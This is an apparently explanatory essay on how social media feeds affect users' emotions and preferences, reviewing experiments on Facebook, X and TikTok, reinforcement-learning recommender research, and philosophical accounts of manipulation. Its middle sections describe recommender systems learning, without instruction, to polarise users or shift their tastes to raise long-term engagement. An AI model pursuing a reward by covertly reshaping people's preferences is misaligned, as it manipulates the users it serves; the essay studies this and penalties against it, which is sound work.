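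Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest here was 0.02. If the word shares followed bell curves and you picked one person who had lost positive posts and one control, the first would be the less positive writer about 50.6 per cent of the time. (The paper gives its smallest effect as 0.001, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.01, so this is probably a misprint.)

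Users who were shown fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words, while those shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer. Facebook may have found this more useful than the finding of emotional contagion, since the test's stated purpose was to see whether emotional posts are more engaging.

The word-counting software treats a post as positive if it contains at least one word from a list of positive words, so "I am not happy" counts as positive. Kramer and colleagues point out that such counts correlate with self-reported wellbeing, and random mistakes would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

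A more serious problem is that the word counts measure the emotions people express, which may differ from what they feel. A man whose friends seem to be having a bad week may keep his holiday photographs to himself out of tact, without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues argue that simple mimicry can't explain their results, because hiding negative posts made people write more positive words as well as fewer negative ones, but tact would have the same effect. They still conclude that people came to "experience the same emotions without their awareness", although nobody asked the users what they felt.

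Nobody had asked the users for permission either. The paper described acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked and Guillory was a graduate student, decided that its ethics rules for human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

The journal, *PNAS*, responded in July 2014 with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a notice by its editor-in-chief, Verma. The journal's policy was to follow the US rules on human research, under which informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow those rules. Verma defended the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

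Facebook's best defence is that it was always testing changes to the feed, so a week of slightly different posts was nothing unusual. But someone can accept software that guesses what will interest her and still object to a test of whether it can make her gloomier. Anyone who used Facebook in English could be selected, so the pool must have included people who were already depressed or grieving.

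### Moving hostile posts on X

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the platform's help. They obtained consent and asked people how they felt. In the 2024 version, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension and agreed to use X on a computer every day for ten days during the 2024 election campaign.

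When a participant opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The server then sent back a reordered feed. This process added about three seconds to the first load.

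After leaving the feeds unchanged for three days, the researchers ran two experiments at the same time for a week, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529 people, it took hostile posts that matched the participant's politics from other participants' feeds and added them to the participant's own. Participants occasionally saw a coloured box among the posts, where they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, or how warmly they felt towards the other party.

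| Compared with controls | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm and excitement, while scrolling | No clear change | No clear change |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Emotions recalled after the experiment | No clear change | No clear change |

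This is much better evidence that a feed can change feelings than word counts are, because participants reported their own emotions and the effects reversed when the researchers reversed the treatment. Most participants (74 per cent) said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The effects were modest. The slider was labeled "none at all" at 0 and "a little" at 25, so a five-point change in anger is a fifth of the way from none to a little. Removing hostility didn't make people calmer or more excited.

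The questions also appeared when the difference between the groups was likely to be largest. They were in a box just below where a hostile post was, or would have been, so people in one group had often just scrolled past such a post and people in the other had not. That may be why adding 11 hostile posts a day changed anger about as much as moving 85 out of the way.

Piccardi and colleagues think the emotional effects were probably short-lived because they found none in the survey after the experiment. They may well be right, but that survey measured emotion differently. People rated from memory, on a five-point scale, how often they had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, and a rough memory could miss a small change. The change in warmth was still there the next day, though for the people who saw less hostility the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06 points,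 which only just excludes zero. The next-day result does not show whether a feed can change attitudes for longer.

The participants had to be partisans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political posts. People who use X on their phones, mostly to follow football, might respond less. The experiment did not significantly change participants' time on X, likes or reposts, although a larger study might find a small effect.

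### Depression and videos about relationships

In August 2026, news reports linked personalised feeds to depression. In *Ученые объяснили феномен ухудшения настроения из-за алгоритмов социальных сетей*, published in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, Баюшкина (2026) wrote that personalised recommendations may strengthen a person's existing emotional state as well as reflect it. The description matches "Neural emotional processing of personally recommended short-video content and depressive symptoms", a paper by Carole Leung and colleagues published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in June. A summary for doctors, epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026), describes a much more limited result.

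Leung's team recruited 60 young adults, mostly women, from psychology courses. Each watched one set of videos recommended by their own TikTok or Instagram account and another from new accounts with no viewing history. As they watched, the researchers recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers compared activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, where relatively more activity on the right is associated with more negative emotional processing.

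Participants with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive videos about friends and partners in their personal feeds, and more negative and neutral ones, even after the researchers controlled for sex and total screen time. Their brain activity also tilted further to the right when they watched videos from their own feeds, but not when they watched generic ones. On average across all 60 participants, personal feeds produced no more negative activity than generic feeds did, and participants liked them more. These results do not suggest that personalisation makes people in general feel worse.

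The generic videos make it less likely that people with more symptoms react gloomily to everything. But the personal videos differed from person to person. If one student watches break-up stories while another watches wedding clips, the difference in brain activity may come from the clips. The researchers could show participants each other's feeds to find out whether depressed people respond differently to the same recommendations.

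The study can't show that the feeds caused the symptoms, because the researchers did not assign people to feeds. Gloomy videos might lower someone's mood, or a person who already feels low might linger on gloomy videos and so receive more of them. In Jamie and colleagues' audit, TikTok's system gave more mental-health videos to automated accounts that lingered on them. A recent break-up could also cause both the symptoms and the interest in break-up videos.

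TikTok has acknowledged that a break-up video can "inadvertently reinforce a negative personal experience" for someone whose relationship has just ended, according to The New York Times' *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken*. The company said in 2021 that it had designed its feed to interrupt repetitive patterns. These statements make a loop plausible but do not show how strong it is.

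People's own choices don't settle the question either. In *How to Hack Media Choices to Improve Mental Health*, Russell (2026) reports that lonely students tend to choose media likely to make them feel worse, while depressed or anxious students tend to choose media that might help. If deliberate choices alone shaped feeds, depressed students might be expected to have more cheerful feeds. But loneliness and depression often occur together, and the film a student picks for the evening may be quite different from the video that holds her attention for an extra ten seconds.

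Sixty people is also a small sample. If a study of this size found a correlation of 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.51, or from almost no relationship to a strong one.

Leung's team advises frequent users to follow creators who post positive videos and to reset a stale account so that the system can learn again. Researchers could test the advice about resetting by asking half of a group of volunteers to reset their accounts, then comparing the two halves' symptoms a month later. The team is collecting data on 13- to 16-year-olds, possibly for a long-term study. Such a study might show whether gloomy feeds come before symptoms, but even then something else, such as a break-up, could have caused first the gloomy feed and then the symptoms.

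In some experiments, researchers choose the videos instead of leaving the choice to a recommender. *Brief exposure to uplifting YouTube clips eases depressive feelings* (Petrova, 2026) describes one in which a few minutes of hopeful videos about pursuing goals temporarily reduced feelings of depression and increased motivation. *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content* (2025) compared a week of positively slanted polarised short videos with a week of negatively slanted ones, and found very different emotional effects, along with changes in behaviour and brain activity. Such effects are unsurprising, since people have long gone to the cinema to have their feelings changed. It is harder to tell whether a recommender would pick enough videos of any one kind to matter.

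### What a small average can hide

A small average effect on mood can include a large effect on a few people. Suppose an experiment finds that a new feed lowers mood by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, the size of the largest effect in the Facebook study. Everyone might feel worse by that amount, which nobody would notice. Or 99 per cent of people might feel no different while the mood of the other 1 per cent falls by two standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the range to the bottom 2 or 3 per cent. On a platform with 100 million users, a million people would then feel that much worse.

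Researchers cannot tell these cases apart by comparing averages, but they might by comparing the spread of results. In the second case, the standard deviation would grow by about 2 per cent if the people affected were otherwise typical. Facebook's groups of about 155,000 people were large enough to make this worth checking, but the paper compares only averages. Piccardi and colleagues' groups of a few hundred were too small for this check. The researchers did test whether the effect on warmth towards the other party varied with characteristics chosen in advance, including participants' own party, and found no significant differences.

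A null result can also hide effects on individual users. If a feed cheers up one user in ten and upsets another one in ten just as much, the average effect is zero.

Multiplying a small effect by the number of users can also make it look serious. Kramer and colleagues argued, for example, that even an effect of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013. That figure counts words in status updates and doesn't show that anyone who wrote them was harmed.

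Counting the people affected can mislead too. Suppose 5 per cent of people fall below a chosen point on a mood scale, and a feed then lowers everyone's mood by 0.02 standard deviations. The share below that point rises to about 5.2 per cent, or roughly 200,000 more people on a platform of 100 million. That number is correct, but each of those people moved only from just above the point to just below it.

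Comparisons with historical trends need the same care. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.1-point increase in warmth with undoing about three years of growing hostility between American partisans. This makes a week without hostile posts sound powerful partly because the long-term trend is small, only about 0.7 points a year on a 100-point scale.

Small effects can still matter. Kramer and colleagues reasonably say that the effect they found came from a minor change to the feed, and that many other things affect what people write in a week. A stronger or longer change might have a larger effect, but people might also get used to it, so multiplying a week's effect by 52 wouldn't reliably give the effect of a year.

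### Moments and months

Being angry at a post is different from being unhappy with one's life. Half of Piccardi and colleagues' participants spent less than about 19 minutes a day with X open. If hostile posts raise anger by five points during those 19 minutes and at no other time, the average over a 16-hour waking day rises by

5 × 19 / 960 = 0.1 points

The increase would be larger for anyone who keeps brooding after closing the app, and it could be much larger for someone who argues with her husband about what she read. The study did not follow people closely enough through the day to show whether this happened.

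Studies of lasting wellbeing measure depression, anxiety or satisfaction with life over weeks or months. Leung's team measured depressive symptoms but did not change anyone's feed. Facebook and Piccardi's team changed feeds for only a week, and neither measured depression. So the randomised evidence shows that the order of posts can alter a passing emotion, but the evidence about depression is still correlational.

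### The missing test of targeting

None of these experiments tested a feed that estimates how each person feels and chooses posts accordingly. Facebook's software hid posts because of the words in them, at rates unrelated to the user's mood. Piccardi and colleagues' extension checked everyone's feed for the same eight features. Leung's participants watched what TikTok and Instagram recommended, and the researchers could not tell whether either system had estimated their moods. Aura, the chatbot that responds to its reader's face, comes closest, but its designers studied learning, not feelings.

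A mood-targeted feed might make people feel better than an ordinary feed would simply because it contained more soothing videos, which would have helped on any day. To rule this out, the control group could get feeds chosen in the same way but from the wrong day's mood estimate. A woman who was low on Tuesday, for example, would receive Tuesday's soothing videos on Friday. She would still get videos chosen for her and much the same mixture over the week, so any remaining difference between the groups would come from matching the videos to people's moods at the time.

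A platform that already estimates moods could repeat Facebook's 2012 experiment in a week. Outsiders know about that experiment because a Facebook researcher published it with two academics. After the backlash, a company may prefer not to publish a similar one.

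## How a recommender can learn to change what people want

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the recommender showed her. For example, she can develop a taste for angry posts that outlasts any one burst of anger and makes her easier to keep engaged next month. If engineers reward the software for engagement over weeks instead of for the next click, shifting preferences can become a way to increase that reward, even though nobody asked the software to do this.

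Researchers describe the problem in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The user's *state* is everything about her that affects how she will respond, including her tastes, beliefs and present mood. The *action* is what the recommender shows her. The *reward* is the number the engineers want to increase, such as one point per click. The *transition* is the rule by which her state changes after each action. The software learns to maximise

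total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the first post, r₂ the reward from the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0, the system is short-sighted and considers only the next response. With γ near 1, it has a long horizon.

The software observes only part of the user's state. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she likes politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to read the next article about federal politics. The recommender's choices can change this hidden part of the state as well as the visible record.

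### Ten posts

In this invented example, a feed shows a user ten posts, one at a time, each either a calm post or an outrage post. A calm post always earns 0.5 points of engagement. The first outrage post earns 0.4, and each one the user sees raises the next one's engagement by 0.1, up to 0.9.

| Post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
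| All calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **5.0** |
| All outrage | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **7.5** |

A short-sighted system compares engagement of 0.5 for a calm post with 0.4 for an outrage post and shows the calm one. Since the user never sees any outrage, the comparison never changes, and total engagement over ten posts is 5.0. A system that counts all ten posts equally accepts slightly lower engagement at the start by showing outrage, and reaches a total of 7.5. A system needs only a little foresight to prefer all outrage to all calm. It does so once engagement with the next post counts for just over half as much as engagement with this one (γ above about 0.51).

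The engineers set the system to maximize engagement over ten posts, and this user engaged more after her tastes had changed. The system can therefore learn to make people angrier even though nobody instructed it to. It doesn't need a variable for taste if it can show outrage-provoking posts to enough users and record what they do afterwards.

Now suppose that only half of users are movable, and the rest stay at 0.4 however much outrage they see. Showing outrage to everyone earns an average of (7.5 + 4.0) / 2 = 5.75, which is still more than the 5.0 from calm posts. If an emotional signal, such as a pattern of late-night viewing, identifies the movable half, the system can show outrage to them and calm posts to everyone else, raising the average to (7.5 + 5.0) / 2 = 6.25. The people who dislike outrage are also better off because they no longer see it, so complaints might fall.

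The system could find the movable half of its users without reading anyone's emotions. If responses had no noise, two outrage posts would be enough, because the second would earn 0.5 from a movable user and 0.4 from anyone else. The system could then switch the others back to calm posts and average 6.15, and the emotional signal would add only 0.1 to that. Real clicks are noisy, so the test would take far more posts and the signal would be more valuable, but the system would still have an incentive to change what users want if the signal were removed.

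A penalty for shifting the user's preferences could make calm posts the better choice for the system. Ten outrage posts move the user's response from 0.4 to 0.9, a preference shift of 0.5. If the system loses λ points for each unit of shift, outrage scores 7.5 − 0.5λ, which is below the 5.0 for calm when λ is greater than 5. With a penalty that large, no mixture of calm and outrage scores higher than calm alone. But somebody has to measure the shift, and a log of clicks does not contain it.

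### Estimating a shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate how a recommender changes users' preferences from records that platforms already keep. In their method, a vector u represents a user's preferences, a vector x represents an item, and engagement depends on how well the two match. The preferences change over time and nobody can observe them, so a model has to infer them from the user's choices.

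The model learns from histories of what a feed offered and what each user picked. At each step it estimates the user's current preferences. A fixed formula then turns that estimate, together with the next set of items on offer, into a probability for each choice:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x among the items) × e^(β u·x)

β measures how consistently the user picks what she likes. Training adjusts the model until its predicted choices match the real ones. To forecast the user's preferences under a new recommender, the researchers let it offer some items to the model, draw a simulated choice, add the items and the choice to the history, and repeat.

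They then need to decide which changes to worry about. Instead of defining a bad shift, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" and penalise departures from them. One safe case is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is whatever change would have happened if she had used a feed that picked items at random, which they call the natural shift. The new objective, at each step, is

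r(current preferences) + ν₁ r(initial preferences) + ν₂ r(random-feed preferences)

Each of the three terms is a rating of the item she picked. If the feed has led her to love something she would once have hated, the first term is high and the second is low. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the influence of the preferences she might otherwise have had, and both were 1 in the experiments.

The experiments used simulated users, because no one can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users chose more consistently when their preferences lay in some parts of the circle than in others. Consistent users generate more engagement, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving people's preferences to those parts. The simulated users also shifted their preferences towards what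 they expected the feed to offer, an assumption taken from a theory in economics.

| Recommender | Engagement | Rated by initial preferences | Rated by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

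The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users in one region of the circle. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items they now picked had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both baselines.

The penalty reduced engagement by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, below the level of even the ordinary short-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would need a strong reason to accept it.

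In those runs the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would want to train on the learned model first, to avoid experimenting on people. Training on the model worked almost as well, with sums of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model was less reliable for measuring how bad a recommender was. For the unpenalised long-horizon system it estimated a sum of 8.91, but the true sum was 6.33. Its estimates still ranked the systems correctly, but an alarm set to trigger below 8, for example, would not have gone off. One likely reason for the error is that a recommender that changes people's preferences a lot produces histories unlike any in the training data.

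The researchers also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they say that not all real settings will be like this. The experiment shows that the incentive can produce large shifts and that a penalty can restrain them, but it doesn't estimate how often either happens on real platforms.

### The trouble with a baseline

In the ten-post example, a random feed would also strengthen the user's taste for outrage, because about half the posts it showed would be outrage. Under the preferences she would have developed from that feed, ten outrage posts would score about 6.2 and ten calm posts 5.0, so the term meant to protect her would favour outrage. With all three terms weighted equally, the outrage posts would total about 17.7 and the calm posts 15.0.

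Her initial preferences are a safer baseline in this example, but can be a poor guide when people have good reasons to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Bob, a user whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. By his original standards, showing him conspiracy content is worth −100. Once he believes it, he rates each further item at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at the time he gives them will convert him whenever it has more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

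Judging every step by Bob's original preferences prevents this. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he signs up, a recommender following this rule will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their 2024 paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that, in many settings, the best action under it is to do nothing. The analysis also applies to emotions, which the paper counts, along with beliefs and preferences, as part of the state from which a person evaluates what she sees.

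### Foresight that nobody built in

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that keeping a recommender short-sighted takes more than setting γ to zero. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A news recommender built to predict clicks accurately could cause such a shift by making users more predictable, or by driving away the unpredictable ones.

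They call an incentive hidden when a learning method would not pick it up even with unlimited training, though changing the method can reveal it. To test for hidden incentives, they built a small game in which cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point now and raises it by one point on the next turn. A learner that optimizes only its score on the current turn should never cooperate, and ordinary learners of this kind almost never did.

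The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and copies of the best regularly replace the worst. The learners then often cooperated, especially in large populations, although each was still short-sighted. Some had cooperated by chance and were receiving the resulting rewards when the learners were compared, so population-based training copied them. Even without population-based training, another standard method, Q-learning, went wrong in three of five runs.

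A simulated news feed gave a similar result. Its users became more interested in whatever topic the feed showed first, and used the service less if that topic bored them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built these reactions into the simulation, so what they found was that the training method made the shift larger. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weak systems may pass a test that stronger ones would fail. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the game but did not work well in the news feed.

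A company's product testing can also act as an outer selection process. Suppose a team tries twenty versions of a ranking formula for a month each, all optimizing only for the short term, and keeps the one that brings the most people back. If that version succeeded by changing people's tastes, the team would have selected it without knowing why it worked. The selection would favor effects that appear over a month, even though no part of the software planned ahead.

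Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to see what strategy it would learn. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Loosely following field research on polarisation, they assumed that users who see content from the opposing side become more attached to their own. They did not give the recommender this rule, and it used Q-learning to maximise clicks.

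For left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing posts, which the users had become keener on. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it learned to recommend centrist posts. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in its training.

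A much simpler policy, which picked sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best, got a similar number of clicks. It is worrying that the software consistently learned to polarise people for so little extra reward, but this also means that a company that ruled out the strategy would lose almost no clicks. The simulation used five kinds of user and a rule its designers wrote, so it shows only that an ordinary learning method can discover such a strategy where one exists.

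Their definition of user tampering is useful well beyond the simulation. A recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation it would not have learned to make in a world where its recommendations had no effect on what users want.

### Opinions on X

Gauthier and colleagues' seven-week randomised experiment on X in 2023 is the best evidence so far that a working feed algorithm can change people's views. Of the 4,965 American users who completed it, about 1,200 had previously used the chronological feed. Roughly half of them switched to the algorithmic one. Compared with those who stayed put, they were

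- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine.

A combined index of their political attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The switch had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how hostile they felt towards the other side or how satisfied they were with life. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, although the sample was too small to be sure.

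The other 3,750 or so participants were already using the algorithmic feed. About half of them switched to the chronological feed, and their attitudes did not change significantly. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm shows people accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, which they follow and keep seeing after turning it off. In support of this, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

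Nature Asia's press summary, *Social sciences* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the effects persist even after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment did not follow anyone through that sequence. The people whose attitudes changed were not the people who turned the algorithm off, who had been using it before the study began. The second group's views did not revert, which is consistent with lasting influence. But people who seek out the chronological setting may respond differently from people who never touch it. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they could not observe.

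None of this shows that X's software had learned to change opinions because it was rewarded for doing so. The formula Twitter was using a few months earlier ranked posts by predicted immediate reactions. A system like that can promote conservative activists simply because people respond to their posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had received nearly five times as many likes, on average, as posts in the chronological one. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks changes in attitude may be a by-product of ranking for attention. Or someone at the company may have preferred this mix of posts, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

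To find a learned strategy, researchers would have to apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test or a similar one. They could look for posts that the system showed despite low expected engagement because similar posts had raised engagement weeks later. They would also need to know whether changes in users' opinions made those users more engaged. This would require access to X's models and logs, but the experiment was independent of the company.

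### Books, and a campaign that outlived itself

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for preference shaping in public Amazon data. He started from the theory that companies profit from predictable customers and so have a reason to make tastes harder to change. His measure, Barrier-to-Exit, applies to people whose ratings for a category of books, such as thrillers, go from unusually high for them to unusually low. It adds up the ratings they give the category between those two points. A high total means someone had to rate many books before the change in their taste was clear.

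The barrier rose by about 1.8 per cent a year between 1998 and 2018, or 43 per cent over the whole period, after adjusting for how actively people rated books. The trend is statistically very clear, but the cause is unclear. The data include people's ratings but not the recommendations they saw, and Amazon's system probably relies more on what people browse and buy. The barrier could also be measured only for people who rated many books and then changed their minds, about 50,000 of some 15 million raters. Rystrøm acknowledges that he did not find a "smoking gun". The study had no comparison group without recommendations, so another change in who reviews books on Amazon, or in how they review them, could have produced the same trend.

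Behaviour can also change permanently because the software has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did on the platform, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. Several patterns in the data, including which categories the feed went on to favour, suggested that the recommender's adaptation, and not persuasion alone, explained the lasting effect. Someone who saw only the clicks could easily have concluded that the campaign had given people new tastes, so it helps to ask people what they think, as the X experiment did, as well as watch what they do.

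### How short-sighted real feeds are

Most of the theory concerns software that plans ahead, but the ranking formulas that companies have published mainly predict what a user will do with a single post. On that evidence, a typical feed does not use the ten-post strategy.

But companies do want engagement to last. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (July 2026) reported that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, had added rewards for longer-term outcomes to several parts of its service, and that these rewards improved measures of engagement and retention in live tests. One of them is for getting people to use Pinterest for things beyond their established interests. This is close to rewarding a preference shift, though usually a harmless one, as when someone who came for recipes starts planning a garden. Pinterest's system predicts these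 outcomes and balances them against immediate engagement, which is very different from the step-by-step planning in the simulations. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that deployed recommenders optimize only for the next click.

Short-sighted systems can shift preferences as well. If outrage posts started at 0.6 in the ten-post example, a system with no foresight would show them, and the user's taste for them would grow. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses this kind of case mathematically. It models a recommender designed for users with fixed tastes, but the users' tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. The more the recommender sticks to items that have done well, instead of trying others, the more it can polarise its users. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, by researchers at Facebook, reports a related result.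 If people become even slightly keener on what they already like each time they see it, then under mild assumptions their preferences have no stable point, and repeated exposure can keep strengthening them.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who resist by deliberately ignoring some recommendations to protect their own preferences. In the model, under some conditions, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions, but the users also consume less content. Few people may be able to do this in practice, since they would first have to notice that their preferences were drifting.

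So what people want can shift even when a recommender has no foresight. A recommender with foresight may also show people things they don't yet like because of the effects this will have later. Removing foresight prevents that but leaves the ordinary drift, and Carroll and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that shortening the planning horizon can create other incentives for influence.

### Other things that change tastes

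Newspapers, schools and friends change what people want, often on purpose. Most people wouldn't want a music service to preserve the taste they had at fourteen. Krueger and colleagues distinguish software that has no incentive to change preferences from software that has an incentive to keep them the same. They generally prefer the first, because it leaves people free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

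The numbers in the example of Bob and the conspiracies could equally describe a man who finds his first few operas tedious and then comes to love opera. A system that maximized the sum of his ratings would recommend opera, because his gains from every later evening would outweigh his loss at the start. Carroll and colleagues point out that telling a different story about the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. Whether it counts as manipulation therefore depends on facts that the numbers don't include, such as how the change came about and whether he would endorse it.

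Personalised feeds can fit their influence to each person more closely than a newspaper can. An editor who prints a furious front page sends it to every reader, including those who will cancel their subscriptions. A recommender can test which readers respond to anger and show the others something else, and it can easily repeat the test every day. The movable user in the ten-post example would click on the tenth post whether she ended up glad to have discovered a cause or wishing she had never opened the app.

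## When using someone's feelings becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the definition they choose affects which recommenders count as manipulative. Three invented cases bring out the differences:

- A music service estimates that a listener is stressed and plays her calm songs.
- A video feed estimates that a fifteen-year-old girl feels low and shows her shopping videos.
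- A feed that aims for replies has learned to show people posts that make them angry, although nobody at the company wanted this.

### Influence that people don't notice

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion offers a person reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to her. Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, but she knows what is happening. A manipulated person doesn't notice or doesn't understand the influence, so she carries out someone else's plan and thinks the decision was her own.

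Suppose a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends wave martinis under his nose, they are tempting him, but he can see what they are doing. Now suppose he plans to spend the evening drinking, though he admits that staying sober would be the better decision. Other friends secretly arrange to post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and the articles change his mind. Susser and colleagues say that these friends have manipulated him, so manipulation can leave someone better off. It usually exploits a weakness, and it is more worrying when it targets a particular person, but the only essential feature is that the influence is hidden. The hiding must also be intentional, because people expect accidents to affect their choices but don't expect secret meddling.

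The shopping feed is manipulative by this definition if the company deliberately conceals why the videos appear when they do. The music service is harder to judge. It isn't manipulating the listener if it tells her what it is doing, but soothing her secretly looks rather like the case of the friends with the calorie articles. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same three philosophers, defines online manipulation more narrowly, as covert influence that targets and exploits people's vulnerabilities. By that definition, a service meant only to calm her down probably isn't manipulative.

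The anger feed isn't manipulative on either definition, because nobody meant to hide anything. That could change once someone at the company finds out what the feed is doing. Nikita Bier says that before X changed its formula, it knew angry replies were bringing people more of the same content. A company that knows this and lets users believe their feed just reflects their interests is at least close to hiding something.

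*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, still defines AI manipulation in terms of hidden influence, as covertly steering someone towards an objective concealed from them.

### Influence that ignores people's reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing, but she begins to doubt her decision.

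Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Victims might then seem partly to blame for not being more alert, and governments might try to educate the public instead of restraining companies. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely.

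In cases like Zaire's, Susser and colleagues think that someone who can see an influence and resist it, but gives in, has been moved by bad reasons and not manipulated. It also matters how much Zaire knows. She understands how targeting works in general, but she may not know why a particular advertisement appeared on a particular evening.

Klenk's own view is that a manipulator chooses a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see a reason to do what the manipulator wants. A politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulative by this standard. A later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), extends the idea to software by looking at an influence's function instead of anyone's intention. Making a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whatever the website's designers intended.

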